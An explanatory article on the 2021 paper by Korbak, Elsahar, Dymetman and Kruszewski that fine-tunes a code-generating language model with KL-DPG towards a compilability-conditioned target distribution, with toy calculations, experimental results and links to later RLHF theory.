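# Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints: The 2021 Paper by Korbak, Elsahar, Dymetman and Kruszewski

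## The paper and the distribution it aims for

*Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints* is a 2021 machine learning paper by Tomek Korbak, Hady Elsahar, Germán Kruszewski and Marc Dymetman. It is about a language model that generates short Python functions, many of which do not compile. The authors defined the probability distribution that the model would have if it produced only compiling code and otherwise changed as little as possible. They then fine-tuned the model to approximate that distribution, and its code compiled more often without becoming shorter or more repetitive.

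Korbak was then at the University of Sussex and did the work as a research intern at Naver Labs Europe, a laboratory of the Korean internet company Naver. According to the biographical page *Tomek Korbak* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, his Sussex doctorate was on reinforcement learning from human feedback, and he later worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI.

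The authors posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 9 June 2021. That August they presented it as a poster at NLP4Prog, a new workshop on language processing for programming, held online alongside the ACL conference. NLP4Prog's programme, *The First Workshop on Natural Language Processing for Programming*, lists it under "Non-Archival Papers", which are presented at the workshop but not published in its volume. It is not among the ten papers in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Natural Language Processing for Programming* (2021).

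### Whole programs and single tokens

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampler draws one, appends it and repeats until it draws an end marker. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the complete program, a(x). Models that work this way are called autoregressive. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019), by Tetiana Parshakova, Jean-Marc Andreoli and Dymetman, points out that because the next-token probabilities sum to one at every step, the probabilities of all complete sequences sum to one too.

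Training improves the one-step prediction on existing code. Nothing in that objective refers to the finished program, while Python's verdict depends on all of it. One function that Korbak and his co-authors sampled from their original model contains a call to `struct.unpack` with one opening parenthesis and two closing ones. The other lines are good Python, and the function still fails. Rare slips also add up over a program. If a model went wrong at one token in two hundred, independently each time, only 53% of its 128-token programs would be free of errors. (The paper's programs had at most 128 tokens.)

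To change a model "as little as possible" one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the authors used KL divergence. For distributions q and r over programs,

D(q, r) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / r(x) ).

D(q, r) is the average, over programs drawn from q, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each program is under q than under r. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The order of q and r matters. If q can produce a program that r never produces, D(q, r) is infinite, whereas a program that only r can produce adds nothing to the sum.

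### The target distribution

The compilability check b(x) equals 1 if Python accepts the text x as syntactically valid and 0 if not. This is a weak test, since another of the sampled functions passes it despite returning `(self.pid,) and (self.pid == 400)`, which serves no visible purpose.

Multiplying the two functions gives P(x) = a(x)b(x), which is the original probability for a program that compiles and zero for one that does not. P is an energy-based model, a function that assigns every sequence a non-negative score, where the scores need not sum to one. The name comes from physics, where physicists write such a score as e^(−E(x)) and call E the energy. Probable programs have low energy, and a program that does not compile has infinite energy. P needs no training because the language model supplies one factor and the Python compiler the other.

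The scores sum to the normalising constant Z, which is the probability that a sample from the original model compiles. In the paper's experiment, Z was 0.56. Dividing each score by Z gives the target distribution p(x) = P(x)/Z, which is the original model conditioned on the program compiling.

In a toy model with four programs, A and B compile and C and D do not, so Z is 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.56, as in the paper.

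| Distribution | A | B | C | D | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model a | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Target p | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 | 0.580 |
| Equal split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.681 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.916 |

Every program drawn from the last three distributions compiles. A generator that only ever prints program A would always pass the check, so the check alone cannot serve as the goal. The target keeps A two and a half times as probable as B, as in the original model. In a later paper, *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024), Kim, Thonet and colleagues, including Dymetman, discuss the same target and stress this property. If a model rates the statement that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as 100 times more likely than the same statement about Africa, and both satisfy the constraint, the ratio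 is still 100 under the target. The target is the only distribution that always satisfies the constraint and keeps all such ratios.

The proof that p is the closest of them takes a few lines. Let q be any distribution that produces only compiling programs. For those programs a(x) = Z·p(x), and therefore log(q(x)/a(x)) = log(q(x)/p(x)) − log Z. Averaging over draws from q gives

D(q, a) = D(q, p) − log Z.

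The term −log Z does not depend on q, and D(q, p) is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. So p is the unique minimum, and its divergence from the original model is D(p, a) = −log Z, or 0.58 nats at Z = 0.56. For the equal split in the table, D(q, p) is 0.101 and −log Z is 0.580.

The figure of 0.58 is the logarithm of 1.79, the factor by which every compiling program's probability rises once the programs that don't compile are removed. The divergence has to be measured in this direction because D(a, q) could not rank the candidates. It is infinite for every q that always compiles, since the original model produces programs that q never does.

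"Closest" means closest to the original model, including its faults. Pointless code that compiles is more probable under the target distribution than under the original model.

### Why the target is hard to sample

For any given program a computer finds P(x) quickly, by running the model over the text and then running the compiler. Producing new programs with the frequencies that p prescribes is much harder if one wants to do it token by token. Write C(s) for the chance that the original model, continuing from the partial program s, ends with a program that compiles. At the empty program C is simply Z. The target's probability for a next token t is then

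p(t | s) = a(t | s) × C(s followed by t) / C(s).

Each ordinary next-token probability has to be multiplied by the chance of compiling after the token, relative to that chance before it.

Suppose that in the toy case A and D begin with the same token, and B and C begin with a different one. The original model opens with the A–D token 54% of the time, and 74% of those openings lead to a program that compiles. For the B–C token, the figures are 46% and 35%. The formula raises the probability of the A–D token to 0.54 × 0.74 / 0.56, or about 0.71, even though no error has occurred by the first token.

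A simpler scheme would leave the probabilities of the openings unchanged and block only the final token that breaks the program. It would produce A 54% of the time and B 46%. Every program would compile, but A would be barely more probable than B, and the divergence from the original model would be 0.648 nats instead of 0.580. Kim and colleagues describe the same distortion in English text with a ban on the word "malaria". Conditioning the model properly makes sentences about mosquitoes and disease risk rarer from their first words on, while blocking the word only when it comes up leaves those openings as frequent as before.

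C(s) is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible continuation. The model in the 2021 paper had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are far too many continuations to list, and no general shortcut is known. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that the exact computation is hard even for a constraint that looks simpler than compilability, which is that the text end at a prescribed length. They construct a model that writes a random true-or-false assignment for the variables of a logical formula, then stops immediately if the assignment satisfies the formula and continues otherwise. The probability of stopping at that length is the number of satisfying assignments divided by the number of all assignments. An efficient way to compute it exactly would therefore also count the solutions of any logical formula, which is a #P-hard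 problem with no known efficient algorithm.

In general, a different network cannot be trained to match the target without computing C(s) explicitly. Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve), there are an efficient language model and an efficient check whose target no efficient token-by-token model can reproduce. In their construction, the model generates a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the check accepts only correct solutions. A model that matched the target would give a puzzle nonzero probability only if the puzzle had a solution, so computing that probability would quickly show whether a solution exists. They also point out that standard fine-tuning never reduces any token's probability to exactly zero, so a fine-tuned generator can always produce output that fails the check.

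These are worst cases, built to be hard. They rule out an exact method that works for every model and every check, but they don't show how close an approximation can get on short Python functions.

Some approximations are computed during generation. The algorithm in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) takes the most likely next tokens, simulates a continuation for each with a less compute-intensive procedure, uses these continuations to estimate the chance of meeting the constraint, and reweights the tokens accordingly. This adds computation at every step. The alternative is to learn the approximation during training. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes autoregressive models in general this way, as samplers whose learned next-step probabilities replace the intractable ones of an energy-based model. Korbak and his co-authors took this approach,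 using an algorithm called KL-DPG to fine-tune a generator π until its ordinary next-token probabilities approximated those of p.

### Sampling and discarding

Drawing programs from the original model until one compiles also samples from p exactly, and it needs no training. Each attempt yields a particular compiling program x with probability a(x) and some compiling program with probability Z, so the first one that compiles is x with probability a(x)/Z, which is p(x). The average number of attempts is 1/Z, about 1.8 here.

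Korbak et al. decided against sampling programs and discarding those that fail to compile because they had interactive code completion in mind, where a tool suggests the next tokens while a programmer types. A compiler normally checks only finished code (*Generative Compilation*, a method for getting compiler feedback on partial programs, dates from 2026), so the tool would have to write and test a whole function before showing anything. The delay would also vary, since at Z = 0.56 about one request in twelve would need more than three attempts. A trained generator makes a single pass and can display each token as it comes, but it doesn't guarantee that the code will compile.

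The case for fine-tuning is weak when the original model needs only 1.8 attempts per success, since each training run took five days on two graphics processors. A tool could draw four programs in parallel, and at least one would compile 96% of the time. The 2021 method was also limited to generation without a prompt, because every prompt has its own Z, whereas code completion always starts from what the programmer has typed. Kim and colleagues recommend plain discarding wherever the original model meets the constraint often enough. Training is more useful when successes are rare. In one of their experiments, the text had to contain the word "amazing", which the original model produced once in 435 samples. A generator trained towards the target, with discarding applied to its output, needed between two and three samples per success.

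Compilability was thus an easy constraint for this model, and better suited to testing the approach than to showing a need for it. An easy constraint helps with testing because discarding the model's samples that don't compile leaves exact samples from the target distribution, which can be compared with a trained generator's output.

### The framework behind the paper

The idea of stating the desired distribution first and then training towards it came from *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021. Their framework covers more than compilability. The user chooses some measurable features of a text and sets the average value that each should have over everything the model generates. For a yes-or-no feature, an average of 100% means that every text must have it, for example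 that all texts must be about sports. An average of 50% constrains only the collection as a whole, for example that half of the texts should mention a woman. The target is again the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model among all those with the required averages.

For constraints on averages the solution has an exponential form:

P(x) = a(x) · exp( λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + … ).

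Here φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features and the λs are weights. To find the weights, Khalifa and colleagues drew a large sample from the original model and adjusted the λs until the reweighted sample had the desired averages.

In their main example, a version of the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, produced text about women 7.4% of the time, and the goal was 50%. There is a single yes-or-no feature, so multiplying the score of every biography of a woman by 92.6/7.4, or about 12.5, makes the two groups equally likely. This corresponds to a weight of λ ≈ 2.5. Raising the share to 100% would take an infinite weight. In that limit, the exponential becomes a filter and the general formula reduces to a(x)b(x).

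The biography generator reached 36.7% after training, according to the paper's table, though the running text gives 35.6%. The target distribution is built to meet the 50% figure, up to a small estimation error, so the shortfall comes from the training step.

For constraints on single outputs, Khalifa and colleagues ran 17 experiments with GPT-2. Nine required a particular word, with frequencies in the original model ranging from 7 in 1,000 samples ("US") down to 6 in 100,000 ("amusing"). Four required a word from a topical list, and four required a label from a classifier, such as "very positive". For comparison they used Reinforce, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with the constraint as its reward. It soon satisfied the constraint almost always, but its text was repetitive, such as "high quality performance high quality performance". When they used P(x) as the reward instead, it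 produced very few distinct texts, and in the "very positive" experiment all 10,000 samples were the same sentence. Their own method stayed closer to GPT-2 than the alternatives and had the best diversity overall, but its average success rate was still below 100%, though rising, when they stopped training after 30,000 steps.

Korbak and his co-authors used this framework in its simplest case, a single yes-or-no constraint on every output, and built their training code on the code that Khalifa and colleagues had released. They applied it to source code instead of English prose and introduced a new kind of constraint. Checking for a word takes only a simple search, and checking sentiment relies on a classifier whose errors a generator can learn to exploit. A compiler checks syntax exactly, and one misplaced parenthesis anywhere in a function is enough to make it fail.

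## The training method and the 2021 experiment

Korbak and colleagues trained their generator π to minimize D(p, π), the forward KL divergence between the target p and π. They used the KL-DPG algorithm from Khalifa and colleagues, who had adapted it from the 2019 method of Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman.

### Deriving the update

Written out, the divergence has two parts:

D(p, π) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log π(x).

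Training changes only π, so the first sum is fixed. To lower the divergence one has to raise the second sum, which is the average log-probability that π gives to programs drawn from p. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the network and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ increases a quantity fastest. The direction to follow is then

Σ p(x) ∇ log π(x).

Ordinary language model training follows the same formula, with a collection of existing texts in place of samples from p. The obstacle here is that p is hard to sample. KL-DPG gets around this by importance sampling, which means drawing programs from some other distribution q, the proposal, and weighting each one to correct for the difference. Multiplying and dividing by q(x), and writing p(x) as P(x)/Z, gives

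Σ p(x) ∇ log π(x) = (1/Z) Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · ∇ log π(x).

The sum on the right is an average over draws from q. The factor 1/Z is the same for every program and only changes the size of the steps, so the authors absorbed it into the learning rate α. For each program x drawn from q, the update is

θ ← θ + α · [P(x)/q(x)] · ∇ log π(x).

At the start, q and π are both copies of the original model, so the weight P(x)/q(x) is a(x)b(x)/a(x), which equals b(x). A program that compiles leads to an ordinary training step, and one that doesn't compile has no effect. KL-DPG therefore begins as ordinary training on the original model's samples that compile, which are exact samples from p.

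From time to time the algorithm estimates D(p, π) and D(p, q), and if π is closer to the target it copies π into q. Khalifa and colleagues estimate both divergences from the programs already drawn. The average of P(x)/q(x) over those programs estimates Z, and

D(p, π) ≈ −log Z + (1/Z) × the average of [P(x)/q(x)] · log( P(x)/π(x) ).

Once q has moved away from the original model, compiling programs get different weights, which offset the changes in how often q produces them. Suppose that in the four-program example q now produces A 60% of the time and B 10%, compared with 40% and 16% for the original model. Each A gets a weight of 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, and each B a weight of 0.16/0.10, or 1.6. A is drawn six times as often as B, but frequency times weight is still 0.40 for A and 0.16 for B.

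Replacing q saves computation, because samples that fail the check don't change the generator. When Khalifa and colleagues required the words "US", "Paris" or "Vampire", training converged much more slowly if they kept q fixed, and the gap was larger for rarer words. There was less to gain with compilability, since only 44% of the samples from a fixed q would have failed the check.

### Matching a target and maximising a reward

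Korbak et al. compare KL-DPG with Reinforce, whose update has the same form. Reinforce draws x from π itself and multiplies ∇ log π(x) by a reward R(x). If the reward is b(x), its first step is the same as KL-DPG's on average, because q, π and the original model are still identical. As π changes, Reinforce continues to give every compiling program a weight of 1, so the programs that π already overproduces get the most reinforcement, whereas KL-DPG reduces their weight.

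Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, explain why the weight P(x)/q(x) can't be treated as a reward. When q equals π, the average weight is Σ π(x) · P(x)/π(x), which is Z for every possible π, so there is nothing to maximise. They also found that KL-DPG's gradient estimates are noisy, as Reinforce's are. Subtracting the average weight from each weight reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient, but the 2021 experiment did not yet do this. With the subtraction, a compiling program would count as 0.44 at the first step and a failing one as −0.56, so the update would also push down the probability of failing programs.

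The authors ran Reinforce with two rewards, b(x) and P(x). The four-program example shows what each objective favours.

| Output of the generator | Average b(x) | Average P(x) | D(p, π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.56 | 0.186 | 0.580 |
| Target p | 1 | 0.331 | 0 |
| A and B equally often | 1 | 0.280 | 0.095 |
| Only A | 1 | 0.400 | infinite |

The last three rows tie when b(x) is the reward, because any mixture of compiling programs is optimal. Which mixture the model ends up with depends on the path training takes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in general, an objective without a penalty for moving away from the original model does not depend on that model, which allows catastrophic forgetting.

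Average P(x) is highest when a model produces the single most likely compiling program every time, so P(x) is not a suitable reward either, even though it includes the original model's probabilities. The target has a lower average P(x) than "only A". Only the divergence in the last column has its best value at the target.

### Data, model and check

The training data came from Python150, a collection of 150,000 Python files from GitHub. Korbak and colleagues extracted 713,000 functions from these files, about 250 megabytes of text, all of which compiled and had fewer than 128 tokens. They set some aside for testing and used the rest to train a network with the GPT-2 architecture and 117 million parameters for one epoch, a single pass through the data. This took ten days on three graphics processors and produced the original model a. Only 56% of its samples compiled, even though all of its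 training code did, so the errors can't have come from broken examples.

Korbak et al. implemented the check b(x) with `codeop.compile_command`, a function in Python's standard library that helps interactive interpreters determine whether the user has typed a complete statement. According to the Python documentation's *codeop* page, it returns a code object if the text is valid, returns `None` if the text is only the beginning of something valid, and raises an exception if the syntax or a literal is invalid. They counted only a code object as success, so a generated function that breaks off partway fails even if everything up to that point is correct.

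According to the documentation, the parser can also, in rare cases, stop successfully before the end of the text and ignore what follows, for example after a backslash and two newlines. A generator could in principle learn to exploit this, though Korbak et al. report no such case.

Undefined names also pass, because the check never runs the function: one KL-DPG sample calls `value.strip()` although the function never defines `value`.

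KL-DPG and both versions of Reinforce used the same settings, with 250 updates of 2,048 sampled programs each, or 512,000 programs per run. The authors followed nine measures during training:

- the share of samples that compile;
- the two divergences D(p, π) and D(π, a);
- Distinct-1, which falls when tokens repeat within a program, and Self-BLEU-5, which rises when programs resemble one another;
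- the average length in characters, and the number of nodes in the syntax tree, the parser's representation of a program's structure, as a measure of complexity;
- perplexity on the held-out functions, which is lower when the model gives real code a higher probability;
- violations per character of PEP8, the Python style guide.

### Results

Reinforce with b(x) quickly raised compilability by a large margin and moved equally far from the original model and the target. Most of its functions were one-liners such as `def summary(self): return self._series`. All 14 of its random samples printed in the paper compile, and 11 have a single-statement body.

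A model can easily earn this reward by writing short functions. At the earlier illustrative error rate of one token in two hundred, a 20-token function would have no errors 90% of the time, compared with 53% for a 128-token function. In a follow-up paper, *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) give the same explanation for the short functions that Reinforce produced there.

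Oddly, the two diversity scores improved. Korbak et al. attribute this to the short outputs, which leave less room for repetition. But when they counted how often each token occurred in 1,000 samples from each model, they found that the Reinforce generator had a much narrower vocabulary than the original model.

With P(x) as the reward, compilability didn't improve at first and then quickly rose to 100%. By then the generator was producing essentially one program:

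`def set_OwnerId(self, OwnerId): self.add_query_param('OwnerId', OwnerId)`

The 16 samples from this generator printed in the paper are all identical. This is the "only A" row of the table. The slow start probably has to do with how small the rewards are. If each token of a 60-token function had a probability of one half, the whole function would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, and rewards that small hardly change the network until it happens to favour a few very likely programs.

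KL-DPG was the only method that raised compilability while lowering the divergence from the target. Length and syntax-tree size decreased slightly, token diversity stayed fairly close to the original model's, and perplexity and style violations improved a little. The paper shows the final compilation rate only in a plot. Seven of the 14 printed samples compile, but so small a sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

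The divergence does provide a lower bound. If a share s of the generator's programs compile, and π′ is its output with the failing programs removed, then

D(p, π) = −log s + D(p, π′).

At the start, s is 0.56 and the second term is zero, so the total is 0.58 nats. Because neither term can be negative, any generator with a divergence below 0.58 nats must produce code that compiles more than 56% of the time. Reinforce reduced the first term almost to zero, but it went wrong because the second term grew.

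The slight loss of length is not necessarily a defect, because the target's programs are shorter on average than the original model's. If half of the original model's functions had 20 tokens and half had 128, with the error rate from above, removing the failures would raise the share of short functions to 63%. The authors compared lengths with the original model as a whole and did not report the average length of the original model's compiling samples, so it is unclear whether KL-DPG shortened programs more than the target requires. It may have, since all seven of KL-DPG's compiling functions among the printed samples have bodies of one or two lines, whereas four of the original model's eight are longer.

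To see which errors training reduced, Korbak et al. sorted failures by Python's error message. They used 500 samples from each model and repeated the sampling three times. The general message "invalid syntax" accounted for 30% of all the original model's samples, or about two thirds of its failures, and the rest of the failures fell into many smaller categories. KL-DPG and Reinforce with b(x) both reduced nearly every category of error, so KL-DPG's gain did not come from fixing one frequent mistake.

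### Why perplexity improved

Fine-tuning for one goal usually makes a model worse at predicting its original training data, but here the model became slightly better at it. Korbak and colleagues conjecture that the compilability constraint gave the generator information about real code that the original model had not fully learned. They point to a similar effect in earlier work by Parshakova and co-authors, and expect the benefit to shrink with more data and longer training.

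Every held-out function compiles, so each one gains 0.58 nats of log-probability under the target, spread over all its tokens. For a 50-token function, that would lower perplexity by about 1%. Even an exact match to the target would therefore bring only a small improvement, consistent with the "slight" decrease that Korbak et al. observed. For style, they offer a simpler explanation, that code which compiles also tends to follow PEP8.

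### Comparisons the experiment lacks

The experiment supports only the narrow claim that, on short Python functions from one small model, KL-DPG improved syntax with much less damage to the model's output than two simple forms of reinforcement learning. The experiment didn't measure whether the functions do anything useful, and the generator still produced some that fail to compile. The confidence intervals on the error frequencies come from repeated sampling of trained models, so they don't include variation between training runs.

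Both baselines were also easy to beat, since neither is trained on an objective whose optimum is the target distribution. The usual remedy at the time was KL-regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a penalty for diverging from the original model. Korbak and colleagues criticise this method as unstable, citing Khalifa and colleagues' experiments on English text, but they did not run it on code.

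The strong drift under b(x) does not show that reinforcement learning always makes a model forget. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on language and robotics models. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better and tended towards solutions with a small KL divergence from the original model. The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, which can pull a model towards data very unlike its own output, while Korbak and colleagues compared it with the distribution closest to the original model that produces only compilable code. Reinforcement learning can preserve more than supervised training does and still end up far from that distribution.

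Plain training on filtered samples would have been a more informative baseline. KL-DPG starts out that way, and with compilability as the constraint, training could continue that way. Drawing 512,000 programs from the original model and keeping those that compile would yield about 287,000 exact samples from the target distribution, with no importance weights and no changing proposal. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement required KL-DPG.

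Khalifa and colleagues had tried filtering in one case. They drew a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing" and fine-tuned on most of them. When the model predicted held-out texts best, only 56% of the texts it generated contained the word, and higher rates came with overfitting. The compilability experiment could have used about seventy times as many examples, which would have reduced overfitting. But having many examples doesn't guarantee success. Khalifa and colleagues remark that a rule that accepted half of all sentences according to a hash, in effect at random, would be very difficult to train for. Python's syntax, by contrast, follows rules that a network can partly learn.

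The experiment also lacks constrained decoding, in which the sampler blocks tokens that would make the text invalid. Korbak et al. mention earlier work that combined neural networks with grammars, but they didn't test such a system. Constrained decoding is a serious alternative for checking syntax alone, because a parser can reject many errors long before the function is finished. It would distort the distribution in the way described earlier, and measuring D(p, π) for both methods would have shown which came closer to the target.

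### Function names as prompts

Korbak et al. state that the method is restricted to text generated without a prompt. This restriction comes from absorbing 1/Z into the learning rate. With prompts, the factor would be 1/Z(c), where Z(c) is the share of the original model's completions of prompt c that compile. Leaving it out would multiply each prompt's contribution by Z(c). A function name whose completions compile 90% of the time would then count nine times as much as one whose completions compile 10% of the time, and the prompts that most need improvement would get the least training.

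The paper nevertheless shows completions of `def close`, `def fit` and `def generate_samples_with_prompt`. The authors supplied these names only after training, which is possible because a generator that works token by token can continue from any opening. A generator that matched p exactly would complete every function name as the original model does, restricted to completions that compile. An imperfect generator is not guaranteed to do this for openings that were rare in its training samples.

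The paper prints three completions for each function name and model. For `def close`, every completion from every model compiles. Over all three names, 5 of 9 compile for the original model and 6 of 9 for KL-DPG, so the samples only illustrate the models' output and don't measure compilability. The generator that almost always wrote `set_OwnerId` without a prompt also has 6 of 9 that compile. Its completions differ from one another, so it had kept some ability to write other functions. For `def close`, one calls `self.buffer.flush()` and another calls `self.job_closed.remove(self)`.

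## From compilable code to human preferences

No program can check whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or inoffensive the way a compiler checks syntax. For such goals, developers mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of texts, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which text they prefer, and developers fine-tune the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly. In 2022, Korbak, his doctoral supervisor Christopher Buckley and Ethan Perez extended the reasoning behind the code paper to RLHF.

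Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite the code experiment as a case of "distribution collapse", alongside cases from translation, summarisation and dialogue. They argue that collapse happens because maximising any average reward amounts to searching for the top-scoring output or outputs. More thorough exploration doesn't prevent this, and neither does a better reward, since even if the top-scoring text really were the best one, nobody would want a model that writes nothing else.

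The authors argue that a full distribution is useful even in translation or summarisation, where a single best output might seem enough. They say that it also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most probable output is often poor. The second point is weaker than it looks, because the most probable output need not be the one with the highest reward.

### The target behind a KL penalty

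RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a reward r(x) and a weight β, the quantity to maximise is

average r(x) over draws from π − β · D(π, a).

Korbak and colleagues, in their paper on reinforcement learning and distribution matching, prove that this objective has a hidden target distribution,

p_β(x) = a(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z_β,

where Z_β makes the probabilities sum to one. Writing out the reverse KL divergence from a generator π to this target gives

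D(π, p_β) = average of [ log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β ] + log Z_β.

Multiplying by β and rearranging,

average r(x) − β · D(π, a) = β log Z_β − β · D(π, p_β).

The left side is the training objective, and β log Z_β does not depend on π. Raising the objective therefore means lowering D(π, p_β), and the maximum is at π = p_β. If a network cannot represent p_β exactly, its best parameters are those that minimize the reverse KL divergence D(π, p_β).

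In the four-program example, let the reward be the compilability check, so that r = b.

| β | A | B | C | D | Share that compiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.554 | 0.222 | 0.153 | 0.071 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.646 | 0.258 | 0.066 | 0.031 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.711 | 0.284 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 99.5% |
| towards 0 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A stays two and a half times as probable as B in every row, and as β falls towards zero the optimum approaches the 2021 target. At exactly zero the penalty disappears and all mixtures of compiling programs tie, as they did under Reinforce with b(x). A very small β is only slightly better in practice, because training noise can easily hide the difference it makes. At β = 0.01, with a reward that runs from 0 to 1, the target scores only 0.003 higher on the objective than a generator that prints only A.

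Korbak and colleagues consider distribution matching more general than reward maximisation because the user states the target openly and can ask for averages, such as half of all biographies being about women. They hold that a reward for single texts cannot express this. However, their own theorem implies that at β = 1, a reward of about 2.5 for every biography of a woman, equal to the weight λ in Khalifa and colleagues' work, has exactly Khalifa and colleagues' target as its optimum. The remaining difference is that reward maximisation provides no way to find that value.

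### Choosing a target and approximating it

The formula for p_β has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and their normalised product is the posterior. The correspondence is literal if r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text has some property, such as being inoffensive. At β = 1, the optimum is then the original model conditioned on that property. Compilability is the extreme case, because the probability that a given piece of code compiles is always 1 or 0. KL-regularised reinforcement learning fits a manageable distribution to the posterior by minimising reverse KL, which statisticians call "variational inference".

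Korbak, Perez and Buckley see the main benefit of this view as separating two tasks, defining the desired distribution and approximating it. For a chatbot that must never swear, one can define b(x) as 1 for texts without swear words and 0 for the rest, and use a(x)b(x) as before. One can then approximate the target by fine-tuning or by discarding bad samples. Either task can go wrong. In the code experiment, a pointless function that compiles is a fault of the target, while a syntax error from the trained generator is a fault of the approximation.

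*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same target but does not retrain the language model. Its method is for agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps, built on commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot change. It runs 15 attempts at a task in parallel. At chosen steps, a small trained network estimates how much more reward each attempt will earn, and the method drops weak attempts and duplicates strong ones. This estimate plays the same role as C(s), the chance that a partial program will end up compiling.

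On SciWorld, a benchmark of simulated science experiments, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.673 with this method and 0.616 with the best of 15 independent attempts. On TextCraft, a crafting game, the method lowered GPT-5.1's score from 0.889 to 0.790. Hwang and colleagues suspect that it discarded some promising attempts. All these scores are for the highest-reward attempt in each batch, so they measure how well the method finds a good result, not how closely its outputs follow the posterior.

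### Forward and reverse KL

KL-DPG lowers the forward divergence D(p, π), and KL-regularised reinforcement learning lowers the reverse divergence D(π, p_β). Each divergence is zero only when the generator matches its target, so the direction matters when the generator does not match its target exactly. Measuring two imperfect generators from the four-program example against the 2021 target p shows how much the direction matters.

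| Generator | Forward, D(p, π) | Reverse, D(π, p) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.580 | infinite |
| Only A | infinite | 0.336 |

The original model scores better on the forward measure, although 44% of its programs fail to compile, while the generator that repeats one program scores better on the reverse measure. Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, use this difference to explain why models' outputs often become less varied after RLHF. Pretraining lowers a forward divergence from human text, so it penalises a model for missing anything people write. If human approval stands in for the probability that a person would write a text, RLHF lowers a reverse divergence, which penalises only outputs that people would not produce.

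The reverse divergence from p is infinite for the original model, and it stays infinite throughout training because a fine-tuned network always leaves some probability on programs that fail to compile. KL-regularised reinforcement learning therefore has to use a softened target with β above zero, whereas KL-DPG can target p itself.

KL-DPG's weight P(x)/π(x) acts as a reward that depends on the generator, so the gradient of the average reward has two parts. One comes from the change in which programs the generator produces, and the other from the change in each program's reward. With a KL penalty, the second part averages to zero, so "reward maximisation" is an accurate name. With P(x)/π(x), the average is always Z, so the two parts cancel exactly. KL-DPG uses only the first part, which moves the generator towards the target.

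Korbak, Perez and Buckley conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. They argue that reinforcement learning without a target distribution degenerates, while KL-DPG, which has a target but is not reinforcement learning, works well.

### Less noise from a baseline

Subtracting the average weight, called a baseline in reinforcement learning, makes KL-DPG's gradients less noisy. That average stays at Z throughout training, so the algorithm can estimate it from all the samples drawn so far. When the samples come from a proposal q, the amount to subtract is Z·π(x)/q(x). The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged because it contributes Z times the gradient of Σ π(x), which is zero since probabilities sum to one.

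Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline on ten English text tasks with the smallest GPT-2. On the six tasks that imposed a requirement on every text, they also ran Reinforce and a KL-regularised method by Ziegler and colleagues. The table below covers four of these six, and each cell gives the share of texts that met the requirement, followed by D(p, π).

| Requirement | Original model | KL-DPG | KL-DPG with baseline | KL-regularised RL |
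|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "amazing" | 0%; 6.02 | 65%; 2.57 | 69%; 2.10 | 82%; 4.56 |
| A science word | 6%; 2.79 | 52%; 2.27 | 54%; 1.78 | 100%; 6.10 |
| A politics word | 7%; 2.65 | 58%; 2.70 | 49%; 2.01 | 100%; 8.46 |
| Positive sentiment | 17%; 2.06 | 59%; 1.68 | 60%; 1.67 | 98%; 5.70 |

The baseline improved constraint satisfaction in seven of the ten tasks and brought the generator closer to the target in nine. (The paper's caption says ten, but in a task that combined sports with gender balance, the divergence rose from 0.24 to 0.87.) The benefit was clearest when each update used few samples. With 256 samples per update, KL-DPG with the baseline needed a million samples before half of its texts contained "amazing", and without the baseline it never reached half. With 2,048 per update, KL-DPG with the baseline needed four million. Measurements on two tasks, with three training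 runs each, confirmed that the gradients were less noisy with the baseline.

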